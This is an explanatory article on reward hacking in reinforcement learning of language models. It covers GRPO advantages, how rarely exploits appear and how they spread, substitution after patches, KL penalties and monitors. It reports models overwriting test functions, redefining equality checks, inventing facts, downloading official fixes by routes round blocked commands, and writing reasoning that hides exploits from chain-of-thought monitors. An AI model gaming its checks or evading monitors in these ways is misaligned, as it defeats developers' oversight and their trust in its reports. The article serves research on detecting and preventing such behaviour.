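# Training models not to look for new reward hacks

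## How reinforcement learning rewards an exploit

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model to produce high-scoring attempts more often. The score, or reward, is meant to measure how well an attempt does what the developers want, but it can be inaccurate. A *reward hack*, or *exploit*, is behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the task or its scoring (a *loophole*), without doing what the developers intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the problem as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

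Developers can close a loophole once they know about it. But a model that has learned to look for loopholes may find another, and if that also earns reward, training strengthens the habit of looking. This habit already matters outside the laboratory. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

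### The boat race

The best-known reward hack comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI trained an RL agent to play. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points for progress towards the finish. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

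The terms used for language models also apply to the boat game. The *environment* is a training task together with its tools, files and scoring, which here means the game. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward. For the boat it is a points counter, and for a language model it is a program, another model or a person. The loophole was the placement of the targets. The game's code did not malfunction, and the agent broke no rule of the game.

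### One training step

For language models, a common RL algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in order to train a model on mathematics problems. One step runs like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, the current model writes a group of rollouts. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem; other set-ups use fewer.
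3. The grader gives each rollout a reward.
4. The training program converts the rewards into *advantages* and changes the model's weights, so that the text of rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage becomes less so.

The advantage compares a rollout with the others in its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

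Earlier methods estimated how good an attempt was by training a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The advantage therefore depends entirely on how an answer compares with others for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Training strongly reinforces a mediocre answer if the rest of its group is bad. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rewards provide no learning signal. An exploit therefore has to appear in at least one rollout before training can reinforce it.

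Two further parts of the algorithm limit how far the model moves, regardless of how a rollout earned its reward. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability of any piece of text very far in a single update. A *KL penalty* adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model.

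When the grader scores only the finished attempt, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt. Suppose the model lists the files in its working directory, opens a few unrelated to the task, finds the tests and rewrites them. The update makes all of those actions more likely, including the searching that led to the exploit.

### A coding task whose tests the model can overwrite

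Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built an environment that shows the whole process on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 992 programming puzzles of medium and high difficulty. The model's starting performance was about 20 percent. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed all the unit tests, short programs that run the code on sample inputs and check the outputs.

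The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. Naming the function created a loophole, because if the model's own code also defined run_tests(), that definition replaced the real one and the grader ran it instead. A function that did nothing then counted as a pass. Some of the model's subtler replacements printed values without checking them, and others checked only the easy examples given in the puzzle. Wong and colleagues count a rollout as a reward hack when the code passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones. They put code that overwrites the tests but also solves the puzzle in a separate category.

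The researchers did not prompt the model to cheat or train it on examples of cheating, and the exploit earned no more reward than a correct solution. They repeated the training ten times with the puzzles in different orders. In all ten runs without countermeasures, exploits came to outnumber correct solutions.

Much larger models use similar exploits. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 returned an object that redefined the equality operator, so that the scorer's comparison with the right answer came out true whatever o3 had computed. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives them no reward for their test scores, and it reads such behaviour as a sign of what earlier training had taught the model.

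A scoring formula can also contain a loophole, even when there is no code to tamper with. In another environment by Wong and colleagues, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies and earned reward for the number of checkable claims it made, the share that were true, and general quality. When the number of claims counted double, the model filled its paragraphs with invented dates and institutions, although true claims would have earned even more reward. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 (out of 1), while its score for correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

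### Working through one group

For example, a group of 16 rollouts on one hard coding puzzle, scored as above, might include fifteen with code that compiles but fails the tests and one that overwrites the tests. Each of the fifteen earns 0.5, and the one that overwrites the tests earns 3.5. The group mean is 0.6875, and the standard deviation is about 0.726.

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
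|---|---|---|---|
| 15 failed attempts | 0.5 | −0.1875 | −0.26 |
| 1 exploit | 3.5 | +2.8125 | +3.87 |

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that the result depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 in that calculation gives 3.75 and −0.25, which is not a substantive difference.

If an honest solution that passes the real tests replaces the exploit, it also earns 3.5, so the mean, the standard deviation and the advantage of 3.87 stay the same. If the group contains one exploit and one honest solution, each gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the fourteen failures get −0.38. The update depends only on the reward, which is the same for both, so it strengthens cheating and solving equally. When only one response earns 3.5, an honest attempt that fails a single test gets −0.26, the same as nonsense that compiles.

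Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out the gap between rewards when a group contains only two reward levels. One success among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87 whether passing the tests is worth 3 points or 300. The advantage depends on the number of successes, so with eight out of sixteen, each gets only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer in its group, which is useful when the rare success is a correct answer to a difficult problem and harmful when it is an exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a 2025 proposal to leave out the division. In the example above, that would give the success an advantage of 2.81 and each failure −0.19, and the honest solution would still get the same number as the exploit.

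To tell the two apart, developers need information that the reward does not contain. One source is a *monitor*, a separate detector that flags rollouts that may contain an exploit. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds: a language model that reads the code, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Unlike a grader's output, a monitor's output affects training only if the developers choose to use it, which they can do in several ways.

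Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat. The arithmetic supports this for the particular text that earned the reward, but what the model will do in an environment where that text is useless depends on what kind of tendency the training has strengthened.

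### Four things that are easy to confuse

The simplest possibility is that the model repeats a *known exploit*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the test software to skip difficult tests. Such a model need not reason about its reward. It has a habit that was rewarded in the past, and the habit will no longer be rewarded if the developers make the marker ineffective.

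*Exploit-seeking* is a tendency to look for loopholes, including ones the model has never used, so closing any one loophole does not remove it. It can appear even where no loophole exists. On one of METR's programming tasks, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere accessible and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the behavior seemed to have been instilled by training, though it acknowledged that trying to read answers that are not there is an odd sort of cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports the same kind of searching during training itself. In a run that contributed to one of OpenAI's internal research models, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this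 behavior.

*Reward-seeking* means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, who devised a way to measure it, give an example in which a model was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. Reward-seeking can also produce good behaviour without any exploit, since a model that believes its grader rewards honesty may be honest for that reason alone. A reward hack doesn't prove reward-seeking either, because a model can have the test-skipping habit without any beliefs about a grader. Højmark and colleagues still expect the two to occur together in models whose exploits are sophisticated and varied.

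The last explanation is *honest misunderstanding* of the task. METR points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have known that it was hacking. This explanation is much weaker for current language models. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also excluded one task from its count because models used operations that the instructions forbade, and METR could not tell whether this was a learned trick or the models had lost track of the instructions.

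"Exploration hacking" sounds related to these four terms but does not belong with them. Jang and colleagues define it as a model deliberately steering its own exploration during RL to influence how training affects it, for example by avoiding high-reward actions so that it never learns them.

These categories are hard to separate in practice, partly because training can turn one into another. In the coding environment above, a model might first overwrite run_tests() because it read the prompt's mention of that name as a request to write the function. The rollout would still earn a reward of 3.5 and, as the only success in its group, an advantage of 3.87. After enough such updates, the model would overwrite the tests routinely, however it first interpreted the prompt.

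## How training finds exploits, and what it costs to stop the search

An exploit has to appear in a rollout before training can reinforce it, but a training run collects thousands of rollouts, so even a very rare exploit is likely to turn up eventually. If an exploit appears in each rollout with probability p, the chance that N rollouts contain at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N rollouts lack it.

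### How soon a rare exploit turns up

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues presented an earlier version of the coding environment in which a model can overwrite run_tests(). Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of its answers. Each training step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 puzzles. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt to cheat is about 21 percent in a single step and 90 percent within ten steps. The table also gives the chances for exploits that are ten and a hundred times rarer.

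| Probability per rollout | Within 1 step | Within 10 steps | Within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Qwen3-4B) | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.009% | 2% | 21% | 90% |
| 0.0009% | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |

If an exploit is made ten times rarer, training takes about ten times as many steps to reach the point where it is likely to appear, but a long enough run will still get there.

The calculation assumes the same p on every puzzle, although the model may cheat more often on some than on others. It also counts failed attempts to cheat, such as a replacement test that the model's own code does not pass. Those earn no extra reward, so the first exploit that training can reinforce comes somewhat later than calculated.

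Some exploits are so improbable that training never finds them, even when the model knows about them. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment with four open-weight models. They taught the models about three exploits through *synthetic document finetuning*, which here meant further training on about 70,000 generated articles, papers and blog posts describing the exploits. Without encouragement, the models still hardly ever used them. The two Olmo models learned to hack during RL only after the researchers enlarged the groups of rollouts and loosened the clipping limit, and the two GPT-OSS models never did. But when the prompt described the exploits, models from both families learned to use them, even though the prompt asked them not to.

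### From the first exploit to most answers

In the December 2025 runs, the model probably tried the exploit within the first ten steps, but the exploit became dominant only after 80 to 100 steps. When training ended at 200 steps, the model cheated in about 79 percent of its answers to test puzzles. In another 14 percent, it solved the puzzle but also overwrote the tests. Models trained on the same puzzles without the loophole almost never cheated.

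Part of this delay comes from the small size of each update. The advantage of the first exploits also matters. When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, the first exploit appeared about as early as before, but exploits took slightly longer to spread because the first 50 earned lower advantages. The overall delay was not statistically significant.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing with 325 training runs on similar coding puzzles. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain an exploit. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner, so p alone predicts the onset poorly. More rollouts per puzzle made the onset earlier, as the formula suggests. Changing the learning rate or the order of the puzzles also shifted the onset, which varied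 by chance even between runs with identical settings.

An exploit also spreads more easily if it works on many tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell during training from about 13 percent to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16 percent on average, too close to the starting value to count as a clear rise. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

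The difference arises because all the problems train the same weights. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all of them, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared. The loophole in run_tests() is an extreme case because it can be exploited on every puzzle.

### Honest solutions come from the same search

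Making the model explore less to keep it from finding the exploit may do more to keep it from finding honest solutions, because training also relies on random sampling to solve puzzles that the model cannot yet solve reliably. With 992 puzzles and 200 steps, each puzzle received about 52 rollouts in the December runs. If the model has a 0.09 percent chance of solving a particular puzzle honestly in each rollout, the chance that a solution ever appears during training is about 5 percent. An exploit with the same probability works on any puzzle, so all 51,200 rollouts count towards finding it. General programming skill carries over between puzzles, which narrows the gap, but each hard puzzle still needs its own solution.

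Honest solutions also tend to be longer than exploits. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds in 12 percent of its attempts. With 40 steps, that falls to 1.5 percent. Replacing run_tests() with a function that does nothing takes two lines, however hard the puzzle is.

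### Lower temperature and entropy

The sampling *temperature* (T) controls how randomly the model picks each token. The sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the first token of an exploit has a probability of 1 percent at T = 1 and a single alternative has the other 99 percent. The exploit token's probability drops to 0.14 percent at T = 0.7 and to 0.01 percent at T = 0.5.

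A correct but unusual step in an honest solution becomes rarer by the same amount. Lowering the temperature helps where the right step is already the most likely one, so it makes the model more reliable at what it can already do and less likely to discover anything new. *Let it Calm* (2025), a paper on sampling during RL, describes a similar trade-off, in which a low temperature limits the discovery of new solutions and a high one risks nonsensical text.

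A moderately low temperature is not enough to prevent reward hacking. All ten unmonitored runs in the November 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues ended in hacking, although they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Lowering the temperature after training also does not remove an exploit the model has already learned. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on models that could tamper with either the test file or the problem statement. One model, which had learned from example answers before RL, cheated in 85.0 percent of its answers at a temperature of 1 and in 96.3 percent when it always chose the most likely token. Another, trained with RL alone, cheated about 60 percent of the time at both settings.

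*Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Many training programs add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for keeping that spread wide. Removing the bonus makes rare behaviour rarer, whether it is an exploit or a new way to solve a problem. But if the spread narrows after an exploit has become common, the model will seldom sample the honest alternative, so training will have little chance to bring it back.

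### A stronger KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a reference model during training, and it is larger for behaviour that the reference model rarely shows. If the reference model gives a type of answer with probability q, training the model to give it every time incurs a penalty of at least ln(1/q), multiplied by the penalty's weight. ln(1/q) is 1.6 for a correct solution that the reference model finds 20 percent of the time, and 7.0 for an exploit that it finds 0.09 percent of the time. The penalty therefore discourages the exploit more, but it would equally discourage an honest solution that the reference model finds only 0.09 percent of the time.

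More precisely, Li and colleagues point out that when training fully optimises the reward minus the KL penalty, two answers to the same prompt that earn equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model solves a puzzle 20 percent of the time and cheats on it 0.09 percent of the time, honest solutions would still outnumber exploits by about 220 to 1. If it never solves the puzzle, only the exploit would become more likely. Real training falls short of this optimum because it takes a limited number of steps on weights that all the puzzles share. Wong and colleagues' ten unmonitored runs also had a KL penalty, but at a weight of 0.001 it did not stop the exploit.

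Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried a KL penalty weight of 0.05 in the same coding environment, again with Qwen3-4B. They tested the trained models under four system prompts (general instructions placed before the task). After ordinary GRPO, the model cheated in 42 to 55 percent of answers, depending on the prompt. The stronger KL penalty reduced this to zero under all four prompts, but it prevented most of the useful learning. Under the prompt used in training, accuracy was 38.0 percent before training, 45.4 percent after ordinary GRPO and 40.7 percent with the penalty. Under every prompt, the penalised model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

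The size of that loss is uncertain, because accuracy after ordinary GRPO varied by about 6 points between runs. The fall in cheating is much clearer, but it may not last. At a weight of 0.05, the KL penalty for always using the exploit is about 0.35, far less than the 3 points of reward the exploit earns, so the penalty may only have delayed the exploit beyond the 200 updates in these runs. The penalty's effect also depends on where developers apply it. A variant by Zhao and colleagues that applied it only under a different system prompt almost eliminated cheating and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

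A weaker KL penalty can leave the exploit in place and make it harder to notice. Golechha and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on models whose prompts described the exploits. At each weight, most runs learned to cheat, and they learned faster at lower weights. The prompts had already made the exploits more likely, so the penalty probably discouraged them less than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

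The penalty did change the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. With a penalty weight of 0.02, Olmo models often reasoned as if they meant to solve the problem and then submitted an exploit. Without the penalty, their reasoning mentioned the exploit more often. In June 2026 the same team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found this difference in all three repeats with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The team also trained Qwen-2.5-32B once with the penalty and once without. The share of reasoning that did not match the answer was about 70 percent without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

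The team currently attributes the mismatch to applying the penalty to the reasoning as well as the answer. A reference model normally reasons about how to solve a puzzle, so any discussion of an exploit departs from its usual text and is penalized. If the model can write the exploit without discussing it first, it can avoid that part of the penalty and still collect the reward. Applying the penalty only to the answer roughly halved the mismatch, which supports this explanation. The three exploits were short and worked on every problem, so the effect might be weaker for an exploit that takes real reasoning to find. Where the effect does occur, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss many of the exploits.

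KL penalties can also fail, in theory, when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and be no more useful than the original model. This result does not directly apply to a coding test whose reward has a fixed maximum.

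### Stopping early

Developers could also end training before an exploit takes over. In the December 2025 runs, that would have meant stopping before about step 80 of 200 and giving up whatever the model might have learned later. It would not have undone the reinforcement that earlier exploits had received.

Developers can't tell from the reward when cheating begins, so they would need a monitor or a forecast to choose when to intervene. Forecasts from earlier runs are imprecise. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical onset of cheating in five others with identical settings, the average error was about 24 percent. They did better with a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve each puzzle, cheat on it or do neither, and learns from past runs how each batch of results changes those probabilities. After learning from ten runs of a smaller model, the simulator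 predicted the typical onset with an error of about 11 percent.

Developers can also use the simulator to postpone the exploit. Deng and colleagues used it to choose a better order for the same puzzles, and runs then lasted 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over. Like lowering p, reordering the puzzles gives honest learning more time but leaves the loophole open.

### Why hard tasks favour exploits

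An exploit gets all the reinforcement on a task the model cannot solve, but honest solutions in the same group weaken its reinforcement. The advantage of 3.87 for a lone exploit among 16 rollouts falls to 1.73 if the group also contains three honest solutions, and to 0.88 if it contains eight. With eight, the honest solutions together get eight times as much reinforcement as the exploit.

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by replacing some of their puzzles with easier ones. They compared three sets of 992 puzzles, on which the untrained model's success rates were 20, 38 and 49 percent. Without a monitor, the exploit took over in all ten runs on the hardest set but in only six of ten on the easiest. That difference is small, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easiest set, and runs with monitors showed the same pattern. Extending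 training on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the results, so the runs that had avoided the exploit were not simply slower to find it.

Hard tasks can also raise p itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes and made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In most of these tests, the models cheated more often as the difficulty rose, even though the experiment involved no training. Researchers also use hard problems to elicit reward hacking so they can study it. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they switched to a set of problems of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent. For the follow-up, they chose problems that the model being trained solved less than 2 percent of the time.

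The drawback of easier tasks is that the model learns less from them. Once every rollout in the group solves a puzzle, the model learns nothing more from it. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, training on easier puzzles did not appear to lower accuracy. Even among runs that learned to cheat, those trained on the easiest set ended about 4 points more accurate on the common test puzzles than those trained on the hardest. But hacking damages accuracy, so the comparison does not show what a model could have learned from the hard puzzles without the loophole.

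Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy puzzles and moving on to hard ones made hacking worse. This may be because that order groups the hard puzzles together late in training, when few honest solutions are available to compete with an exploit.

### When the model never tries the intended strategy

The discovery formula also applies to the intended behaviour. If its probability is close to zero, training never reinforces it, and closing off the exploit would not by itself give the model an alternative. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this problem in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017. Several of the games have both an observed reward, which the model trains on, and a hidden reward, which measures the intended goal.

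One game is a simplified boat race. The agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off a single tile. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them settled on stepping back and forth. For the two largest models, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden reward ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both, so the exploit earned less even on the observed reward. The models found the exploit at once and never sampled completing laps.

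In another game, the shortest route crosses a tile that is punished only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take this route when the supervisor was absent, although it still counted as a violation under the hidden reward. None of these models had shown a gap between the two scores before training, so RL created it.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several standard remedies, all on top of a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01:

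- They assigned credit to individual moves instead of whole rollouts. This made no difference, because the rollouts contained no better strategy to credit.
- They told the model to consider unexplored parts of the grid. It explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it.
- They showed the model its last ten moves instead of its last two, which did not help.
- They added an entropy bonus. At a weight of 0.01 the exploits remained, and at 0.1 the model's output became incoherent.

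An entropy bonus makes individual tokens more random, but completing a lap takes a long series of moves in the same direction, which random variation in single moves is unlikely to produce.

The experiment made discovery unusually hard. Each group had only four rollouts, and the largest model's runs on these two games ended before they fully converged. The prompts also left out the game's goal. In a separate test without training, Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, and its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Some of the failure may therefore come from missing instructions, which developers can fix more easily than a flawed reward.

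## Why fixing known exploits leaves the search for others intact

When developers close a loophole, the exploit that relied on it stops earning reward. Every other working exploit still earns as much as before, so training can reinforce the next one the model happens to try. Switching to a different exploit after developers close or penalise one is called *substitution*.

### Payoffs before and after a fix

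Suppose a model can attempt a hard coding puzzle in three ways. Honest work succeeds 20 percent of the time, exploit A always succeeds, and exploit B succeeds 80 percent of the time. As in Wong and colleagues' environment, code that passes the tests gets a reward of 3.5, and code that compiles but fails them gets 0.5.

| Behaviour | Average reward while A works | Average reward after developers close A |
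|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Exploit A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit B | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Fixing exploit A leaves exploit B as the highest-reward behaviour, far ahead of honest work. The fix also makes training reinforce B more strongly each time it appears. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, twelve use A, one uses B successfully and three make honest attempts that fail. While A works, thirteen rollouts get a reward of 3.5, so B's advantage is only 0.48. Once A stops working, B is the group's only success and its advantage rises to 3.87.

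Substitution does not occur if the model never samples B. It also should not last if honest work earns more reward than B. With this scoring, the model would have to solve over 80 percent of the puzzles honestly, because B succeeds 80 percent of the time.

Average payoffs are only a rough guide, because a model can settle on a mediocre exploit and never sample anything better, as Çağatan and Zhao's models did in the boat race.

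### A penalty on three words out of four

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a task small enough that all its rewards can be listed. A language model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and gets a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer. Colour questions have a deliberate loophole that adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. A monitor flags the last three words but misses "indeed". In the penalty runs, the researchers subtracted 10 from the reward for every flagged answer.

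| Answer | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | −9.9 |

The model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" often without the penalty, and consistently wrote "indeed" with it. Even a penalty of 1,000 points would not have changed the reward for "indeed".

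The bonus is small, but GRPO cancels out the size of the gap, so one answer that earns 1.1 in a group with fifteen that earn 1.0 still gets an advantage of 3.87. The alternative was also easy to find, because 8.0 percent of the model's answers to colour questions used at least one of the four words before training. Most of those (6.4 percent of all answers) used only "indeed".

### One penalised exploit and two open ones

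For their main test, Ward and colleagues used a larger model and the environment that *Countdown-Code* introduced. In the game Countdown, players use basic arithmetic to combine a list of numbers into a target, with each number used exactly once. If the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, a solution is 44 + 19 + 35.

The model receives two short Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a test that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, and it earns full reward if its version of the solution passes its version of the test. The researchers keep a separate copy of the test, which they use only to measure how often the model cheats. The model can cheat in three ways:

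- *Trivial test substitution*: it replaces the test with one that always passes.
- *Constraint removal*: it deletes the check that the answer uses each number exactly once. In the example above, the model could then simply answer "98".
- *Problem substitution*: it changes the problem to an easier one and solves that.

Ward and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and repeated the original paper's preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of those solutions contained cheats. After this training, the model cheated in 4.7 percent of its rollouts: 2.0 percent replaced the test, 1.6 percent removed the constraint, 0.8 percent changed the problem, and the rest cheated in other ways. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains about 16 constraint removals, so RL could start reinforcing that exploit at once.

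The monitor flagged every rollout in which the model replaced the test with a trivial one, and nothing else. Without any countermeasure, the model learned to replace the test in most rollouts. When the researchers penalised flagged rollouts, it stopped replacing the test altogether but removed the constraint check in about 26 percent of rollouts. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results. A larger penalty makes the flagged exploit less attractive, but removing the constraint check still earns full reward.

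Honest solutions also earned full reward, and the model could already solve about 60 percent of the problems before RL. That may be why constraint removal did not spread to most rollouts.

A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Ward and colleagues worked out which model such a developer would choose, given only the rewards and the monitor's flags. Among models trained without the paper's own remedy, gradient routing, the developer would choose a penalised model that cheated in 28 percent of rollouts. Gradient routing confines what a model learns from flagged rollouts to removable weights.

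The researchers deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, so the experiment shows that substitution can happen but does not measure how often. It also does not show a model searching for a new exploit, because the model already occasionally removed the constraint check before RL began.

In some of the original *Countdown-Code* experiments, substitution did not become established. When Khalifa, Khan and their co-authors skipped the preliminary training, six of eight models never learned to cheat during RL and improved at the game. Another experiment penalised all file tampering, which can be detected by simply comparing the files. Cheating fell below 20 percent and the model kept getting better at solving the problems. Even then, cheating earned more reward than an honest attempt on problems the model could not solve, because a detected cheat received between 0.25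 and 0.75, depending on the penalty, while a failed honest attempt received nothing.

Leaving one exploit open can keep others from spreading. In the gradient-routing runs, where trivial test substitution kept its full reward during training, the other two exploits did not spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already using one successful exploit gains less from finding another. In the earlier example, the gain was 0.48 instead of 3.87.

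### Substitution in a developer's own training

Substitution also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in which the model has to fix a bug in a copy of a real software project from GitHub. The project's history can include the official fix, which came after the bug report, so the developers removed later changes from the copies, along with the links back to GitHub.

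Later in training, as the model became more capable, it found other ways to get the fix. It reconnected its copy of the project to GitHub, or downloaded a new copy with tools such as git clone and curl. The model needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off, the developers blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the model that the action was prohibited.

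After that, the developers read rollouts and concluded that they had effectively eliminated reward hacking. The new rule probably worked better because it covered a whole class of downloads. But people reading rollouts only find exploits they recognise, and a command that assembled the link from separate pieces would not match the rule.

### Patching after every round

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers patch every exploit they find and keep training. The researchers built 72 simulated settings governed by written regulations, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed. The model proposed a strategy, and a second language model simulated the outcome and scored it. After each round of training, the researchers turned every successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the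 prompt. Any later strategy that violated a patch scored zero.

In five of the settings based on real rules, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. In a setting based on US drug-patent law, an early patch allowed companies only one 30-month delay to a competing generic drug, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to keep generics off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. The model then turned to tactics that Congress has considered restricting but has not restricted.

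Many of the later loopholes were variants of earlier ones. The patches often addressed a strategy's wording rather than its mechanism, so the model could keep the mechanism and describe it in terms that complied. The reward also directly encouraged the search by including a bonus for strategies that beat the best score so far. Ordinary coding environments have no such bonus, so models may not find loopholes at the same pace there.

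Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20. The larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Developers could stop patching if they found a reward that no behaviour could exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a reward exists. It compares a *true reward*, which measures what the developers want, with a *proxy reward* used in training.

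A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The value of a policy π under a reward function R is

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F^π(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, and F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Later steps can count for less.

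Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. In that case, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms. Ignoring the kitchen changes the difference in value between two sets by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse their order.

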